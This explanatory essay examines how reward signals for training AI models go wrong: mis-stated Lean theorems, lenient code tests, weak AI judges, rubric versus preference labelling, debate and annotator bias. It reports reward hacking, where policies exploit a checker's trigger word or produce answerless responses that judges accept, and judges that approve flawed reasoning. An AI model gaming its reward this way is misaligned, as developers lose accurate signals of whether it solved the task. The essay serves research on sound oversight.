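A proof checker establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous for training, because a policy can earn the reward without solving the intended problem.

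Judging a statement is usually much less work than judging a proof, but it isn't always quick. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Sometimes the code doesn't state the main result at all, as with about 38 of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated those main results.

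Checks on ordinary maths answers tend to be too strict. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Tests of code tend to let wrong programs through, because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 15.3% of a model's samples passed the original tests but failed a larger set, and inspection suggested that about half of these were really wrong. Reference solutions are sometimes wrong too, as 11% were in HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

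How much damage these mistakes do depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. If they are unrelated to an answer's content, they shrink the training signal by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

On the MATH-500 maths problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J was about 0.50. Both values are positive, so training would still favour right answers on average. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%. It reached 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so models don't always tolerate this many errors.

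A checker's mistakes can be much worse when they follow a pattern. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

### Right answers reached by bad reasoning

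A program that compares final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a supplied text. It reports that 49.5% of the attempts with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of these the model corrected its mistake, and in others it ignored the text and used memorised information that happened to be right.

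A developer could have someone grade the reasoning as well. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how well people and AI models do this. They took correct solutions to maths problems and introduced a flaw without changing the final answer, by leaving out a premise, shuffling the steps, deleting a step or replacing the argument with a circular one. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw.

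The 195 human participants caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions, and 80.3% when the final answer was also wrong. This supports the earlier suggestion that a correct final answer makes a false step harder to notice, but the effect was modest. People did little better than chance when a step was missing, perhaps because some saw a shorter solution as acceptable.

The nine AI models caught between 25.2% and 83.4%, with Claude Fable 5 doing best, although every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems. Their reasoning showed that they often solved the problem themselves and then approved the solution because the answers matched. When Sun and colleagues altered open models' internal representations of the final answer to resemble a wrong one, many of the models' verdicts changed. The human participants graded only the easier problems, so the comparison between people and models is rough.

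### Asking about truth separately

A preference label combines everything an annotator cares about, so asking separately whether an answer is true can recover information that the label leaves out. For example, an annotator who prefers a kind but false reply for a four-year-old might readily agree that it is false. The separate question also helps when two annotators agree on the facts but disagree about length, though it doesn't help when an annotator believes the false answer.

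In an early example from 2022, people judged whether replies from DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow broke particular rules, separately from which reply they preferred. They also saw web passages next to its factual claims. They found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. An answer can pass this test and still be false if the passage is wrong.

Asking annotators about each claim narrows the question further. One of the invented answers above had the right conclusion but included the false claim that air scatters violet light less than blue. An annotator asked to mark that claim as true or false would at least have to consider it, and could look it up.

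A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by experts give better results than asking which answer is better. The study used 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a court order or redrafting a contract clause.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show. For some tasks, a lawyer scored one response from each level on an existing expert-written rubric. For others, the lawyer compared the responses in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

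| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first measure and 0 on the second. The gap between the methods looks much larger on the second measure because pooling removes random error. Each pair of levels received about 17 preferences per task, and if 17 independent judges are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time.

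The rubrics did badly partly because they often failed to separate the responses. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. In the rest, the response of higher intended quality usually got more points. A different set of rubrics might have done better.

The result for preferences is also less impressive than it looks, because the better responses were nearly always longer. Always choosing the longer response would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they weren't choosing by length alone. A bigger difference in length also did not clearly make them more likely to choose the better response.

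To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. This time the researchers kept the excellent response and replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than it. The excellent response had won 70.3% of these comparisons before, and now won 43.7%. If length helped the excellent response before as much as it hurt it afterwards, then

- length contributed (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points, and
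- everything else contributed (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points.

Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, with a margin of error from about 44% to 94%. Some of the length effect may not be bias, because a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues, and the longer versions may have been better in ways the researchers didn't intend.

*JudgmentBench* doesn't show that preferences are better than rubrics at finding errors. The researchers used instructions to set how good each response was meant to be, and nobody had established which responses contained false claims. With a rubric, a developer can also see which criterion an answer failed, a practical advantage that the scores don't capture.

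Training against a rubric can reward answers that don't meet it if the judge is weak. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which a weak AI judge scored the model's answers. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. Even accurate scoring doesn't help much if the rubric leaves out what matters. This rise didn't happen with a strong judge, but other AI judges, working without the rubric, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

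### Critiques and debate

An annotator who lacks the time or knowledge to find an error may still be able to confirm one that someone else points out. In a critique, an AI model lists possible faults in an answer, and the annotator decides whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

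In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each side will expose the other's false claims. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF because the judge hears only from the model whose answer is being evaluated.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A consultant argues alone, so it can argue well for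 a false answer with no one to contradict it.

Debate probably succeeded here partly because the judge couldn't see the story, so debaters could quote passages the judge would not otherwise have read. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank in experiments where the judge could read the text.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 non-experts and hid no information from them. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

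After a debate, people's accuracy in choosing between two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. This is good evidence that a debate can correct some false beliefs, which repeated preference labels can't do. But 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. Judging by the percentages, the group probably had 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, so the final figure isn't clearly better than guessing. The best result came from groups whose votes the researchers weighted, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

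Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps weaker AI models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems. A model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

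Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part, but the result suggests giving annotators one specific objection and time to test it. For example, the objection "Deserts have blue skies too" helps an annotator who then checks it against a photograph of a desert.

### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

Giving people time and internet access doesn't always help them find errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide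 their research.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants ended up right on 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, so accepting every GPT-4 answer without research would have been slightly more accurate. After the research, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose on average, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less in those cases, so the research had some value.

The participants' comments help explain this. Several said they had become more confident in GPT-4 because they had found nothing that contradicted it. How much more confident they should have become depends on how likely their search was to expose a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right and a search never turns up evidence against a right answer. Finding nothing should then raise confidence to 94% if the search would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, but only to 79%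 if it would do so 20% of the time. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people without the model or the model alone. The people with the model might have done better simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The result may therefore not show, as it had seemed to, that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

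For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70% overall. Suppose the model is also right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If the person defers to the model whenever they don't know the answer, they will score 40% + 60% × 0.7 = 82%, more than either scores alone, without detecting any errors on the questions they couldn't answer themselves.

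On the general knowledge questions, the re-examined data fit this explanation. People who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Those who sent none did best. Harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so this isn't proof. On questions about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the story and could rarely know the answer, conversation length made no clear difference.

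The main experiment tested only one simple kind of help, with non-experts and an old model, and did not test a full debate. It does show that a developer should compare any form of help with the accuracy people would reach by always accepting the model's answer.

### Getting more from each label

Some improvements need no new technology. A developer can show annotators the same pair of answers twice and give less weight to choices that change. This finds guesses and weak preferences, but someone who firmly believes that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea will choose the same wrong answer both times.

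A "cannot tell" option lets annotators who don't know say so. The sea answer won the invented vote by 52 to 48, but 49 of the people who chose it were among the 70 who didn't know the physics. How much the option would help depends on how many of those 49 really believed the sea explanation, if everyone else among the 70 was guessing and would have ticked "cannot tell":

| Believers in the sea explanation | Votes for scattering | Votes for the sea | Cannot tell |
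|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 13 | 60 |
| 24 | 27 | 27 | 46 |
| 40 | 27 | 43 | 30 |

If 10 annotators believe the sea answer, scattering, the correct answer, wins by two to one. If 40 believe it, the sea answer wins by a larger margin than before, because the option removes the guesses that had helped scattering but not the sincere mistakes.

Sending the question only to people who know the subject would do more. The 30 who knew the physics preferred scattering 27 to 3, a score gap of 2.2. Experts are expensive, so it matters which questions they see. Gupta and Joshi describe training in which a model's own majority answer served as the reference. Buying correct labels for 20% of the problems kept the training from collapsing when researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

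A more ambitious idea is to model what the annotator believed. The evaluators who praised a robot hand for seeming to hold a ball were wrong about what happened, but their praise still showed that they wanted it to hold the ball. Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the person thought they saw. In their model, a person's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. If a developer knows what the person believed, it can work out their values and apply them to the features that are actually present.

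Suppose an annotator who believes the sea explanation rates three answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and cares only about whether an answer is correct and whether it is clear:

| Answer | What the annotator believes | Rating | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reflects the sea | Correct and clear | 5 | 2 |
| Air scatters blue light (clumsily worded) | Wrong and unclear | 0 | 3 |
| Someone painted it | Wrong and clear | 2 | 2 |

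Clarity and correctness are worth 5 points together, and the painted sky shows that clarity is worth 2, so correctness must be worth 3. The sea answer is actually only clear and the scattering answer only correct, so they score 2 and 3, which reverses their order. Without the painted sky, the developer would know only the total of 5. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the values can be fully recovered if the annotator's beliefs about the items shown vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

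This is difficult because the developer has to know what the annotator believes and which answers are correct. A developer that already knows this doesn't need a label for these three answers, though it could use the recovered values to score others. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model's internal features might stand in for a person's concepts, but they haven't tested this with people.

### Can AI judges replace annotators?

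A strong language model can supply more facts than most annotators, processes text faster and doesn't get tired. Recent AI judges have done fairly well on factual choices. GPT-5.2 picked the true statement in 84.8% of Carro and colleagues' cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 85.3%, before reading any debate and without instructions to hold a particular belief. After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on disputed claims about COVID-19. After debates, AI judges assigned personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

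These tests offer a choice between a true and a false claim. Finding an unmarked error in a long answer is harder, and style can sway AI judges there too. The AI grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tended to reward polished structure and technical vocabulary without checking that the key conditions held. Overall, though, it marked proofs too harshly about as often as too generously. Another grader, in *RefGrader* (2025), gave weak proofs too many points but did much better when it could compare proofs with reference solutions.

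Using more AI judges may add little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. They also describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Some judges accepted responses that contained no answer, and policies trained against them learned to produce such responses. Wu found that some judges will also defend a choice they never made.

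An AI judge therefore has many of an annotator's weaknesses, but it doesn't always err on the same questions. A current model is unlikely to mark as correct an answer that says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. But it may make the same mistake as the policy it is judging, especially if the two were trained on similar data.

### Applying the remedies to the sea answer

The sea answer is fluent, false and easy to refute, so most of these remedies could catch it under the right conditions:

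| Remedy | How it could catch the sea answer | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The key gives scattering as the cause | The person who wrote the key believes the sea explanation |
| Separate question about truth | An annotator who liked the wording marks the answer as false | The annotator believes it |
| Claim-by-claim check with evidence | The annotator looks up whether the sea colours the sky | The page they find repeats the misconception |
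| Critique or debate | One side points out that deserts have blue skies | The annotator doesn't test the objection |
| "Cannot tell" option | People who were guessing drop out of the vote | Most of those who remain believe the sea explanation |
| Expert annotators | They know about scattering | The developer doesn't realise that the question needs an expert |
| AI judge | It learned the physics from its training data | The wording or a user's opinion sways it |

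For this question, a reference answer probably takes the least work of these options. A physicist can write one in a minute, and an AI judge can compare every later completion with it. If the reference mentions only that air scatters blue light more than red, the judge may still approve the answer that says air scatters violet light less than blue. To catch that error too, the physicist would have to add a sentence about violet light and the eye.
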